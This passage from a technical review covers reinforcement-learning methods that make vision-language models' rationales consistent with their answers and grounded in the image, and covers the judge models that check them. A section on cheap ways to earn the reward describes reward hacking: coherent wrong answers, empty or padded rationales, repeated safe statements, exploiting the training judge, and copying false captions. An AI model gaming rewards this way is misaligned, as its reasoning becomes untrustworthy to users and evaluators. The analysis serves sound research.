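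Two other results support the same conclusion. Accuracy was higher with the factual checks, which concern only the content of the rationale. Kong and colleagues also added a training objective that varies only the rationale, raising the probability of the correct answer after a good rationale relative to its probability after a damaged one. Their full method reduced the share of descriptions with nonexistent objects from 36.7% to 21.7% in one 7-billion-parameter model, and removing this objective hurt performance more than removing any other component they tested.

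Still, both results suggest that the content of rationales matters, not necessarily that their agreement with the answers does. The factual checks test groundedness. Kong and colleagues made their damaged rationales by deleting the 20% of tokens that drew most on the image, so they were partly comparing rationales with and without visual evidence. Better rationales also do not always bring better answers. In *POVQA* (2025), a study of questions about videos, DPO improved some measures of rationale quality while answer scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

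Correct answers could also be more useful when the model writes rationales because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a rationale that leads to a correct answer is more likely to be sound. Preferring correct responses therefore indirectly selects better reasoning. As with the overlooked blue cup, this can make a model more accurate without making it more consistent. This is probably much of what calibration does, since many of the gains came in categories where LLaVA-1.5-7B had been guessing.

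### An experiment that would decide

A first step would be to measure inconsistency rates before and after calibration. If they did not fall, better agreement could not explain the higher accuracy. Even if they did, agreement might be either a cause of the higher accuracy or only a side effect.

Separating the explanations would take several training runs from the same fine-tuned model, with the same questions and the same amount of training:

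- **Correctness only:** pairs of a correct and a wrong response, chosen without regard to the rationale.
- **Agreement only:** pairs with the same answer and the same description of the image, where only one rationale leads to the answer.
- **Distillation only:** fine-tuning on a larger model's rationales for the calibration questions.
- **Full SRC:** pairs chosen by the original procedure.

In the kitchen table example, an agreement-only pair could be two responses that both list all four cups and answer "4", with one rationale ending in "that makes four" and the other in "that makes three". The set would also need pairs in which both answers are wrong, because a rationale that supports a correct answer also reaches the right conclusion. With only correct answers, the effect of agreement can't be separated from the effect of better reasoning.

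If the correctness-only run matched full SRC, scoring the rationales would be unnecessary for accuracy. Wu and colleagues' explanation would be directly supported if the agreement-only run raised accuracy as its inconsistency rate fell. Testing each model with and without a written rationale would show how much of its gain depends on writing one. Each run would need to be repeated several times, with more questions than MMStar contains, because the disputed effects may be only one or two points.

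## Rewarding consistency during reinforcement learning

Unlike Wu and colleagues, several groups that train VLMs with GRPO measured whether their methods made rationales more consistent with answers. They keep the reward for correct answers and add a signal for whether the rationale supports the answer. The methods differ in where the signal comes from and how they combine it with correctness. The groups trained only Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

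### Answering again with shuffled options

In ACRE, Huang and colleagues turn their shuffle test into a reward. The model's answers before and after the shuffle determine a consistency term, shown here with the weights that worked best:

$$r_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both answers are correct} \\ 0.9 & \text{if exactly one is correct} \\ 0.3 & \text{if both give the same wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{if they give different wrong answers} \end{cases}$$

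ACRE adds this term to the usual reward for a correct first answer and the required format. If a correct first answer earns one point and the format reward is left out, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Consistency term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
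| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

When the first answer is correct, disagreement lowers the reward by only 0.1 points, half the separate 0.2-point bonus for correct responses of 320 to 512 tokens.

ACRE has a larger effect when the first answer is wrong. Suppose the model correctly counts four cups in its rationale but chooses the option for three. Answer-only training gives this response no correctness reward. ACRE gives it 0.9 points if the model chooses four after the shuffle, so a sound rationale can earn a reward despite the wrong letter. However, GRPO applies one advantage to the whole response, so training also reinforces the wrong letter if 0.9 is above the group's average.

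Compared with answer-only GRPO, ACRE raised judged consistency from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista and from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU. Shuffle consistency, which the reward targets directly, rose from 49.8% to 74.6% on MMVU but only from 25.6% to 29.6% on VideoMME.

Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points on two mathematical ones. Nearly three quarters of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare reward weights, so that result is probably somewhat optimistic. The other weights they tried gave between 62.9% and 64.5%, still above answer-only GRPO.

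ACRE needs no judge model and increased training time by only 24%, because the model writes just a short answer on the second pass. But it works only for multiple-choice questions. Like the shuffle test, it lets a model pass by answering from the image and ignoring its rationale.

### Scoring the answer with a reference model

GRPO-CARE, from Chen and colleagues, also works without a judge. It uses a slowly updated reference model to estimate how likely the answer is given the rationale. Every ten steps, the reference model's parameters become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the values in the model being trained.

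The score is the average probability that the reference model gives to the tokens of the answer. For an answer with $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, it is

$$p_{\text{ref}} = \frac{P(w_1 \mid x, t) + P(w_2 \mid x, t, w_1) + \cdots + P(w_n \mid x, t, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})}{n}$$

Here $P$ is the reference model's probability for a token, $x$ is the video and question, and $t$ is the rationale. The score leads to a bonus in four steps:

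1. Keep the responses that are at least as accurate as the group's average. When answers are simply right or wrong, these are the correct ones.
2. Compute $p_{\text{ref}}$ for each and cap it at 0.95.
3. Average the capped scores and subtract 0.01 to get a threshold.
4. Add 0.5 to the reward of each response that reaches the threshold.

Suppose three responses correctly answer that there are four cups, but the third counts three cups in its rationale. Their scores are 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40. The capped scores average 0.75, so the threshold is 0.74. Again excluding the format reward, the first two responses get 1.5 points, the third gets 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.

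Consistency, as judged by GPT-4.1, was 57.9% with standard GRPO and 82.4% with GRPO-CARE. Accuracy on the hardest test set rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. But GRPO-CARE also removes the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and that change alone raised consistency to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%. The consistency bonus therefore accounts for about half of the gain in consistency and a third of the gain in accuracy.

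Chen and colleagues tried two other rewards based on the reference model. A reward proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}$ gave 80.3% consistency and 50.6% accuracy. In the other, the reference model wrote its own answer from the rationale, and the response earned a bonus if that answer was correct. This gave the highest consistency, 86.4%, but only 49.4% accuracy, lower than with no bonus. They attribute the lower accuracy to randomness in the reference model's generated answers.

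Like ACRE's second pass, the reference model receives the visual input. On an easy question, it may assign a high probability to the correct answer regardless of the rationale. Every correct response then gets the bonus, whether or not its rationale supports the answer.

### A small entailment classifier

Asking a large judge model about every training response is slow and expensive. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a small text classifier, based on ModernBERT-large, to do the job in CORA. They treat consistency as entailment, meaning that one text follows from another. The first text contains the question and the rationale, and the second is a sentence such as "The final answer is: four". The reward is

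$$r_{\text{cons}} = \lambda_{\text{cons}} \, p(\text{consistent} \mid q, t, a)$$

where $q$, $t$ and $a$ are the question, rationale and answer, $p$ is the classifier's estimated probability, and $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ is a weight.

GPT-5 labeled the responses used to train the classifier. On held-out examples, the classifier matched GPT-5's labels 97.3% of the time for visual puzzles, 89.2% for spatial questions and 81.0% for mathematics. In mathematics it accepted about a quarter of the inconsistent responses and rejected 14% of the consistent ones, so the reward there is rather noisy.

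Compared with answer-only GRPO, each cell in the table shows CORA's percentage-point change in accuracy, followed by its change in the inconsistency rate.

| Model | CVBench | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +0.3 / −5.3 | −3.7 / +7.8 | +0.9 / −19.4 | +12.3 / −0.1 | −1.1 / +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.5 / −1.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | +1.9 / +5.0 | −1.1 / −8.7 | +1.4 / −1.2 |
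| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.6 / −0.9 | +1.3 / −1.1 | −0.2 / −0.8 | +5.0 / −25.2 | −0.1 / −11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.5 / −0.7 | +4.0 / −7.5 | +1.4 / −3.4 | +0.5 / −12.9 | +0.6 / −10.0 |

Inconsistency fell on every benchmark for the two 7-billion-parameter models, but results for the smaller models were mixed. Cao and colleagues suggest that the small models' incomplete or empty rationales provide little content on which to base a consistency reward.

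The largest accuracy gain in the table, 12.3 points for Qwen2-VL-2B on PuzzleVQA, had little to do with consistency, since 99.9% of the model's responses remained inconsistent. Something else must have improved its answers, or the two training runs differed by chance.

CORA also weighted the consistency signal differently by task. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the signal's weight relative to the task reward was 0.05 on spatial questions and 0.5 on mathematics and puzzles. The small change on CVBench may therefore be due as much to the low weight as to the nature of the questions.

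### Consistency and groundedness as constraints

In Faithful GRPO, Kancheti and colleagues set minimum standards instead of choosing fixed weights. Training maximizes the average reward for correctness and format, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[R_C] \geq 0.95, \quad \mathbb{E}[R_S] \geq 0.95, \quad \mathbb{E}[R_G] \geq 0.7$$

$R_C$ is 1 if a judge model finds that the rationale leads to the answer and 0 otherwise. $R_S$ is the share of the rationale's visual statements that a judge finds accurate. When the training data include labeled boxes around objects, $R_G$ measures how well the model's boxes match them.

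Each requirement $k$ has a weight $\lambda_k$, which starts at 1 and changes after every batch:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k),\ 0,\ 5\right)$$

$\tau_k$ is the required minimum, $\bar{c}_k$ is the batch average, and "clip" keeps the weight between 0 and 5. If consistency in a batch is 85%, the weight on consistency rises by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. At that rate, the weight would take 200 steps to go from 1 to 2. Once consistency exceeds 95%, the weight starts to fall, and the other goals gain relative influence.

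Kancheti and colleagues call these thresholds "hard constraints", but the weights only push the model toward them and don't guarantee that it reaches them. On the test questions, a different judge rated 86.0% of visual statements accurate, below the 95% target for training.

### Adding, multiplying or normalizing separately

The same study compares several ways of combining the signals. Each version starts from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the results are averages over seven spatial benchmarks.

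| Training reward | Accuracy | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box rewards added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and box rewards multiplied | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency constraint only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Full method with fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Full method with adaptive weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The simplest method, adding the rewards, removed most of the inconsistency. It lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, although Kancheti and colleagues say that it "sacrifices accuracy". With these benchmark sizes, the standard error of a difference between two averages is up to about 1.1 points. The full method's 2.2-point accuracy lead over adding the rewards is therefore suggestive, while the 0.8 points from adaptive weights could easily be chance. The differences in inconsistency are large enough that chance is an unlikely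 explanation.

The added and multiplied rewards are

$$R_{\text{add}} = \tfrac{1}{3} R_{\text{acc}} + \tfrac{1}{3} R_{\text{acc}} R_C + \tfrac{1}{3} R_{\text{fmt}} R_G$$

$$R_{\text{mult}} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{acc}} R_C + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{fmt}} R_G$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ are 1 for a correct answer and the required format. Neither includes $R_S$. The full method therefore differs from them in its signals as well as in how it combines them, and the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

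Faithful GRPO computes a separate advantage for each signal, using that signal's own mean and standard deviation within the group, and then adds the advantages:

$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \lambda_C A_C + \lambda_S A_S + \lambda_G A_G$$

The group of four responses to the kitchen table question illustrates what each method does. In the table below, all four responses have the same format and box scores. The last column uses the consistency signal alone, with $\lambda_C = 1$, and compares consistency only among the correct answers.

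| Rationale's count | Answer | Answer-only | Added | Multiplied | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | +1 | +1.51 | +1.73 | +2 |
| Three | 4 | +1 | +0.30 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Four | 3 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Three | 3 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −1 |

Multiplying the rewards gives a correct answer with a contradictory rationale the same advantage as a wrong answer. The model then learns less about which answers are correct, which may explain the lower accuracy. The 19.6% of responses that remained inconsistent are harder to explain, because in this example multiplying separates the two correct responses more sharply than adding does. Perhaps in many groups no response was both correct and consistent, so every response earned zero for that part of the reward, but Kancheti and colleagues do not test this.

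Their argument for separate advantages is partly wrong. They point out that if every response to a question has the same consistency score, the score cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. This is true, but separate normalization doesn't prevent it. If all five responses in a group score 0, their mean is 0 and each one's consistency advantage is

$$A_C = \frac{0 - 0}{0 + \epsilon} = 0$$

The result is the same if they all score 1. A low batch average raises $\lambda_C$, but for this question the larger weight still multiplies zero. The model can learn about consistency only from groups whose scores differ.

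Separate normalization prevents one reward from dominating just because its scale is larger. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group and groundedness has one of 0.05, groundedness has about a tenth as much influence as correctness in a simple sum. With separate normalization and equal weights, the two have the same influence.

Cao and colleagues use separate advantages for the opposite reason. Late in training, most responses to a question may be correct, so a summed reward varies mainly because of consistency. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns minor differences in consistency into large advantages. When they summed the rewards for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inconsistency on CVBench was 1.2%, compared with 7.4% for CORA, but accuracy was 1.1 to 2.9 points lower on all five benchmarks. The summed version lacked CORA's small weights on the consistency advantage, so these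 differences may simply be because consistency counted for more.

Separate normalization can also magnify noise. If CORA's classifier gives two responses probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, their consistency advantages are −1 and +1, the same as they would be if one response were clearly inconsistent. The small weight on this advantage only reduces the damage. Faithful GRPO avoids this problem for consistency because its judge scores each response as either 0 or 1.

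Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards in a group equally. CORA gradually reduces $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ during training on spatial and mathematical questions so that consistency does not dominate later on. But $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ multiplies every consistency reward in the group equally, so under the formulas as printed, reducing it has almost no effect until it falls below 0.05, when CORA switches the reward off.

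### Ranking and resampling

Another way to reward better rationales is to compare correct responses with one another. In the groupwise ranking reward of Jia and colleagues, a judge model reads all the correct responses to a question together and ranks their reasoning, with ties allowed. If $n$ responses are correct, one that beats $b$ others and ties with $c$ gets the score

$$s = \frac{b + c/2}{n - 1}$$

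The method subtracts the average score from each response's score and adds the result to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Three correct responses with no ties would score 1, 0.5 and 0 and receive total rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. A wrong answer always receives 0, so even the lowest-scoring correct response gets a higher reward.

This reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 53.6% with answer-only GRPO to 55.9%. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose more, from 47.4% to 54.7%, so correct answers with inconsistent rationales fell from 6.2% to 1.2% of all responses. When the same judge scored each response separately, whether correct or wrong, accuracy was 53.8%, and 52.3% of responses were both correct and consistent.

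Ranking also provides a training signal when every answer in a group is correct, whereas answer-only GRPO does not. This extra signal may explain some of the accuracy gain. The judge assesses the overall quality of the reasoning, so we cannot credit the gain to consistency alone.

Self-Consistency Sampling, a 2025 method for multiple-choice questions, instead tests whether the answer is stable. It cuts a rationale off partway, has the model complete it several times with slight changes to the image, and lowers the reward if the completions lead to different answers. The method doesn't need a judge, but a model that reaches the same answer whatever its rationale says would get a perfect score.

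### Cheap ways to earn the reward

A model can earn a consistency reward without reasoning any better, for example by giving wrong answers that match its rationales. Suppose an image shows four cups, and correctness and consistency are each worth one point. A response that counts three cups earns one point whether it answers "3", which is consistent, or "4", which is correct. A model that cannot reliably find the fourth cup therefore loses no reward by changing its answer to match its rationale.

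Cao and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini during training on spatial questions. On CVBench, the inconsistency rate was slightly lower than CORA's (6.0% vs. 7.4%), but accuracy was also lower (75.3% vs. 78.2%), and more responses were consistent but wrong (22.1% vs. 19.0%). They suggest that GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge influenced its scores. Its scores may also have been a stronger signal that trained the model to follow its rationales more closely, even when they were wrong. Neither reward was restricted to correct answers.

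Rewarding consistency only when the answer is correct prevents models from gaining reward for coherent wrong answers. Faithful GRPO applies this restriction to its rewards for consistency and for the accuracy of visual statements, and GRPO-CARE and groupwise ranking also give their extra rewards only to correct responses. ACRE, however, gives 0.3 points for repeating a wrong answer. On MMVU, accuracy was 64.3% without this reward, 65.6% with 0.3 points and 62.9% with 0.5 points.

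The results of Faithful GRPO suggest that rationales become consistent even with wrong answers, although responses with wrong answers never earn the reward. About a third of its answers were wrong, yet only 1.7% of all its responses were inconsistent. Even if every inconsistent response had a wrong answer, about 95% of the wrong answers would still have followed from their rationales.

Empty rationales are harder to prevent. When the correct answer is 4, a response of "It must be four" followed by "4" is consistent, so it can earn the full reward under a judge that only compares conclusions. In GRPO-CARE, naming the answer at the end of the rationale should make that answer very probable under the reference model. The cap at 0.95 removes the reward for pushing the probability higher, but the rationale still doesn't have to give any reasons.

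Some methods discourage empty rationales. CORA's training labels mark a rationale with no conclusion as inconsistent, although one that states a conclusion without reasons could still pass. The ranking judge can place an empty rationale below a fuller derivation if another correct response contains one. ACRE's length bonus discourages very short responses, but a model can also earn it by padding.

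A groundedness reward offers only limited protection, because a rationale whose only statement is a true visual one has a perfect share of accurate statements. A model could also keep that share high by repeating a safe observation. Kancheti and colleagues print a response from Faithful GRPO whose rationale states four times that an image contains three giraffes. The response is correct, consistent and grounded, but the repetitions add no evidence. This single example doesn't show that the reward caused the repetition.

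A model might also learn to exploit the judge used in training. Kancheti and colleagues guard against this by using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as the judge in training and GPT-5.4 in testing, which makes their low inconsistency rate more convincing. CORA's evidence is less independent, because GPT-5 labeled the classifier's training data and also judged the final results.

### When consistency rewards meet misleading prompts

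Zhao and colleagues tested whether consistency and resistance to misleading text can be trained together. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions on spatial relations and counting, and added 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. A correct answer in the required format earned 1 point, and the format alone earned 0.1.

In some runs, 40% of the spatial and counting prompts were altered. A quarter of these had a false caption, a quarter had a true one, and the rest began the model's rationale with either a false or a true statement. The true captions and statements were included so that the model could not succeed by always rejecting the added text.

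With the answer-only reward, accuracy rose during training, but consistency generally fell. Adding geometry problems, where the answer usually depends on written steps, did not prevent this. The altered prompts did not prevent it either, although they made the model much better at answering correctly despite a false caption. They helped less when the rationale began with a false statement.

Zhao and colleagues then gave credit for a correct answer only if a Qwen3 judge rated it consistent with the rationale. This kept consistency close to accuracy throughout training on ordinary prompts. It also generally increased the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. A model from the same Qwen3 family judged the final responses, so some of the improvement could reflect what these judges accept rather than greater consistency.

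Like the multiplied reward that Kancheti and colleagues tried, this reward gives a correct but inconsistent answer no credit for being correct. Yet it preserved consistency, while theirs left almost a fifth of responses inconsistent. Their poor result may be specific to their setup, because they also multiplied the format reward by the box score and used different data and judges.

Combining the consistency reward with the altered prompts made training unstable, and it often collapsed. The model learned to copy the text it was given. In one test, the question was what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and a false caption said it was celery sticks. The model repeated the caption as its rationale and answered "celery sticks". A model trained on the same altered prompts without the consistency reward described the image in its own words and correctly answered "carrot sticks".

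The model can easily earn this reward by copying true captions. Half of the added captions were true, and repeating one makes the rationale and answer both correct and consistent. When the caption is false, the model has to reject it, describe the image correctly and answer accordingly. It faces a similar problem when its rationale begins with a false statement. Under the answer-only reward, it could ignore the statement and still earn full credit for the correct answer, but the consistency reward gives full credit only if it also corrects the rationale.

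In another test, the rationale began with the false statement that one person stood to the right of another. The model trained with both changes wrote only that the answer was therefore "right", then answered a yes-or-no question with "right". This resembles the empty rationale described above, and it is also wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the base model could not reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad in the text it received. A consistency reward trains the model to follow that text but does not train it to recognize when the text is wrong.

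Their runs also varied widely between random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as which responses the model samples. Sometimes the seed mattered more than the choice of training data. The published results for ACRE, GRPO-CARE, CORA and Faithful GRPO give a single figure for each setup, with no range across seeds, so accuracy gains of one or two points are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The evidence that Faithful GRPO reduces inconsistency is much stronger, because all three versions with separate advantages ended with inconsistency rates below 2%, compared with 26.1% for answer-only training.

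## Whether the rationale describes the image correctly

A judge needs the image to detect that a rationale mentions a red cup that isn't there. A judge that reads only the text accepts such a rationale as long as the answer follows from it.

### Checking one step at a time

Uppaal and colleagues developed a method that requires no training and no reference rationales. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, receives the image, the question and the rationale, and works through them in three steps:

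1. It briefly describes the image.
2. It labels each sentence of the rationale as a perception step or a reasoning step.
3. It labels each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

The result is the unfaithful perception rate:

$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{number of unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{number of perception steps}}$$

"Unfaithful" here means ungrounded. The rate pools the steps from all responses, so long rationales count for more. If one response has one ungrounded step out of four and another has one out of one, the pooled rate is 40% (two of five steps), while averaging the two responses' rates (25% and 100%) would give 62.5%.

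The rate does not count omissions, such as the overlooked blue cup. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) starts from the image instead. It uses Gemini 3 Flash to list the relevant visual facts, given the image and the correct answer, and then measures how many of these facts a response states and how many of the stated facts it then uses.

### False descriptions and correct answers

Uppaal and colleagues show examples of correct answers after false descriptions and of wrong answers after true ones, and report that accuracy corresponds only weakly to groundedness. In *MM-THEBench*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared rationales from larger models with reference steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and people had corrected. Fewer than 15% of correct answers had a hallucination in the rationale, compared with more than 30% of wrong answers. These hallucinations include errors of knowledge and reasoning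 as well as false descriptions, so the share of correct answers with a false description is also below 15%.

The next table shows how often the answer was wrong overall, and how often it was wrong when the rationale contained a perception error or a reasoning error.

| Model | All image questions | With a perception error | With a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.4% | 48.5% | 80.0% |
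| GLM-4.5V | 36.9% | 55.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38.9% | 59.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.0% | 60.7% | 81.3% |

About 40% to 50% of the responses with a perception error still had a correct answer. Huang, Yao and colleagues conclude that perception hallucinations "rarely lead to wrong answers", but their figures don't support "rarely". Answers were wrong about 20 percentage points more often when the rationale misdescribed the image. Some of that difference may arise because hard questions produce more perception errors and more wrong answers.

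Wrong answers often follow true descriptions too. If 30% of a model's wrong answers follow rationales with a hallucination, the judge found nothing invented in the rationales for the other 70%. Some of those rationales probably left out something important, and others may contain errors that the judge missed. The judge, Qwen3-32B, had only the text and the reference steps, so it could easily miss a false detail that the reference did not cover.

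A model can also describe the image correctly and then fail to use the description. In *Faithful-MR1*, Vision-SR1-7B stated many of the relevant facts, but about half of the facts it stated correctly were either unused or used with inconsistent values. *SPD-Faith Bench* found a similar gap in a larger model, GLM-4.5V, which scored 92.5% for perception but only 58.3% for the faithfulness of its reasoning on pairs of images with several differences.

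### Regenerating false steps

Uppaal and colleagues also tried to correct ungrounded steps while the model was still writing. The procedure uses a second model as a detector:

1. The VLM writes a rationale.
2. The detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first perception step that misdescribes something relevant to the question.
3. The VLM receives the image, the earlier steps and the false one, and rewrites only that sentence. It gets up to three attempts to satisfy the detector.
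4. The VLM writes the rest of the rationale again from that point, and the detector checks the new steps.

If the detector rejects "Two white cups stand in front of the teapot", the model might write "Three white cups stand in front of the teapot" and then count again. Rewriting everything after the error matters because later steps may depend on the rejected sentence.

They tested four open models, all built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the steps before and after correction.

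| Model | Benchmark | Ungrounded perception steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

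The share of ungrounded steps fell by more than half in every case. Accuracy rose in five of the six cases, but MMVP has only 300 questions, and the changes on it ranged from nine fewer correct answers to 20 more. The gains on MMEvalPro (2,200 questions) and HallusionBench (1,000) are too large to be due to chance.

But those gains may not come from better descriptions. The detector is a stronger model, and each rejection gives the original model information about the image. For example, if the question is whether a woman is wearing a hat and the detector rejects the sentence saying she isn't, the model has effectively been given the answer. Comparing the procedure with simply telling the model that its answer was wrong would show how much of the gain comes from such hints, but Uppaal and colleagues did not make this comparison.

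Results with other detectors also suggest that a model's reasoning steps can become better grounded while its answers become less accurate. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's rate of ungrounded steps on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 2.1%, almost as far as with Claude, but accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.0%. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, the rate fell only to 6.5%, and accuracy was 33.3%. The method, which Uppaal and colleagues call "self-reflection", works well only when a stronger model checks the steps.

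Many errors also remained uncorrected. The detector flagged 5,532 steps, and the VLM fixed 38% of them on the first attempt and another 22% on the second or third. For the remaining 40%, the procedure keeps the last failed attempt and continues. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe the details in these steps correctly.

A rewritten step can pass the detector by becoming vaguer. "There are some cups on the table" is true, but it doesn't help with counting them. It still counts as a complete correction in the unfaithful perception rate, and the procedure doesn't require the new sentence to be as informative as the old one.

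### When the judge misreads the image too

The judge is also a VLM, so it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If both mistake the half-hidden blue cup for part of the teapot, the judge will accept the false claim that there are only three cups. The judge may also reject a correct rationale, and the correction procedure would then push the model toward replacing a true statement with a false one.

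Uppaal and colleagues validated their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, on 300 of ThinkLite-VL's responses. Two of the researchers counted the perception steps and the ungrounded steps in each response. They measured how closely these counts agreed with the judge's using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when agreement is perfect. The correlation was 0.93 for perception steps but 0.69 for ungrounded steps. For ungrounded steps, it ranged from 0.56 on school science questions to 0.82 on university-level ones.

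Matching counts of ungrounded steps do not show that the judge and the people flagged the same steps. In one printed example, the rationale says that one solution contains five particles and the other four, and the annotator records two perception steps, one of them ungrounded. A judge that rejected the correct particle count and accepted the wrong one would record the same numbers.

The two Claude models agree closely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected ungrounded steps with an F1 score of 97.8% against Claude 4 Sonnet's labels. (F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are really ungrounded with the share of ungrounded steps that are flagged.) Neither model matched the human counts nearly as well, so the two may share some errors, although F1 and the intraclass correlation are not directly comparable. The correction procedure revises steps until one Claude model accepts them, and another Claude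 model then measures the improvement, so any shared errors would exaggerate the improvement. The low rate with the Qwen detector is reassuring because it shows that the improvement doesn't depend on using two models from the same family.

Judges do much better when researchers plant the errors. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) took two rationales that both reached the correct answer, inserted a visual error into one, and asked judges to choose the better one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

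| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 (with thinking) | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% |

These scores probably overstate how well judges catch natural errors. Chen, Yao and colleagues used questions that several models had already answered correctly, so the judges could probably identify the relevant details in the images. A judge could also detect a planted error without using the image, because the error conflicts with the rest of the rationale.

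*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a test that removes the second problem. The test has 1,000 true perception steps and 1,000 with one subtle change each, all taken from visual puzzles. The judge assesses individual steps, and the correct labels come from the puzzles' exactly known contents instead of another judge. But the images are simple puzzles, so a good score would not guarantee good judgments about photographs.

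Comparisons with people give very different results depending on the task:

- *WindowsWorld* (2026) had Qwen3-VL-Plus check 518 intermediate goals in computer tasks, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of two people (kappa 0.87). Most disagreements came from visual ambiguity, such as a window that covered the result.
- *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) found few disagreements between GPT-4o and people, but shows a case in which GPT-4o accepted a response despite a false explanation and people rejected it.
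- The judges that Lee and colleagues tested on persuasive images agreed with people much less closely, as described earlier.

Checking whether a photograph shows what a rationale claims is a broader task than checking whether a file is open. People also disagree more about whether a photograph matches a rationale, so some of the disagreement with judges comes from the question itself.

A model that performs well overall may still fail to recognize when it can't see something. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred labels in scientific figures so that models couldn't infer them from context. GPT-5.2 invented the missing content in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. Yet the two scored almost the same on describing intact figures, at 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100. A judge that fills in unreadable details might confirm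 another model's invented details or replace them with its own.

One precaution is to use judges from different model families. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which concerns audio, does this by using two unrelated models to label errors. *Grounding the Score* (2026) instead lists the visual claims on which a rationale relies, extracts structured evidence from the image once, and compares the claims with that evidence. This makes verdicts easier to trace, but the comparison will miss any detail that the extraction missed.

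### Linking steps to regions of the image

A rationale is easier to check if it points to what it describes. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B-IT to follow the name of each important object with the coordinates of a point or a box. They then used GRPO with rewards for correct answers, the required format and accurate locations. For points, the location score for each labeled object or group of objects is

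$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of objects that the model marks correctly, $FP$ is the number of surplus or misplaced points, and $FN$ is the number of objects it misses. If the model marks the three white cups and misses the blue one, the score is $6/7$, or about 0.86. Unlike the unfaithful perception rate, this reward penalizes omissions.

The reward is much weaker at catching invented details. Zhang, Deng and colleagues do not penalize objects that match nothing in their labels, because the labels may not cover everything useful in the image. A model could therefore add a nonexistent red cup under a separate name without lowering its location score. The reward also checks only where an object is, so it does not detect other false claims in the sentence about that object.

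Accuracy rose on all six counting and spatial benchmarks, for example from 22.7% to 37.7% on MultihopSpatial with boxes and the location reward. A comparison model trained to reason without coordinates scored only 4.8%, but its responses had become steadily shorter during reinforcement learning, so the gap between the two is weak evidence about the value of coordinates. Comparing box training with and without the location reward is more informative, and there the reward improved accuracy on all six benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The reward for points had no consistent effect.

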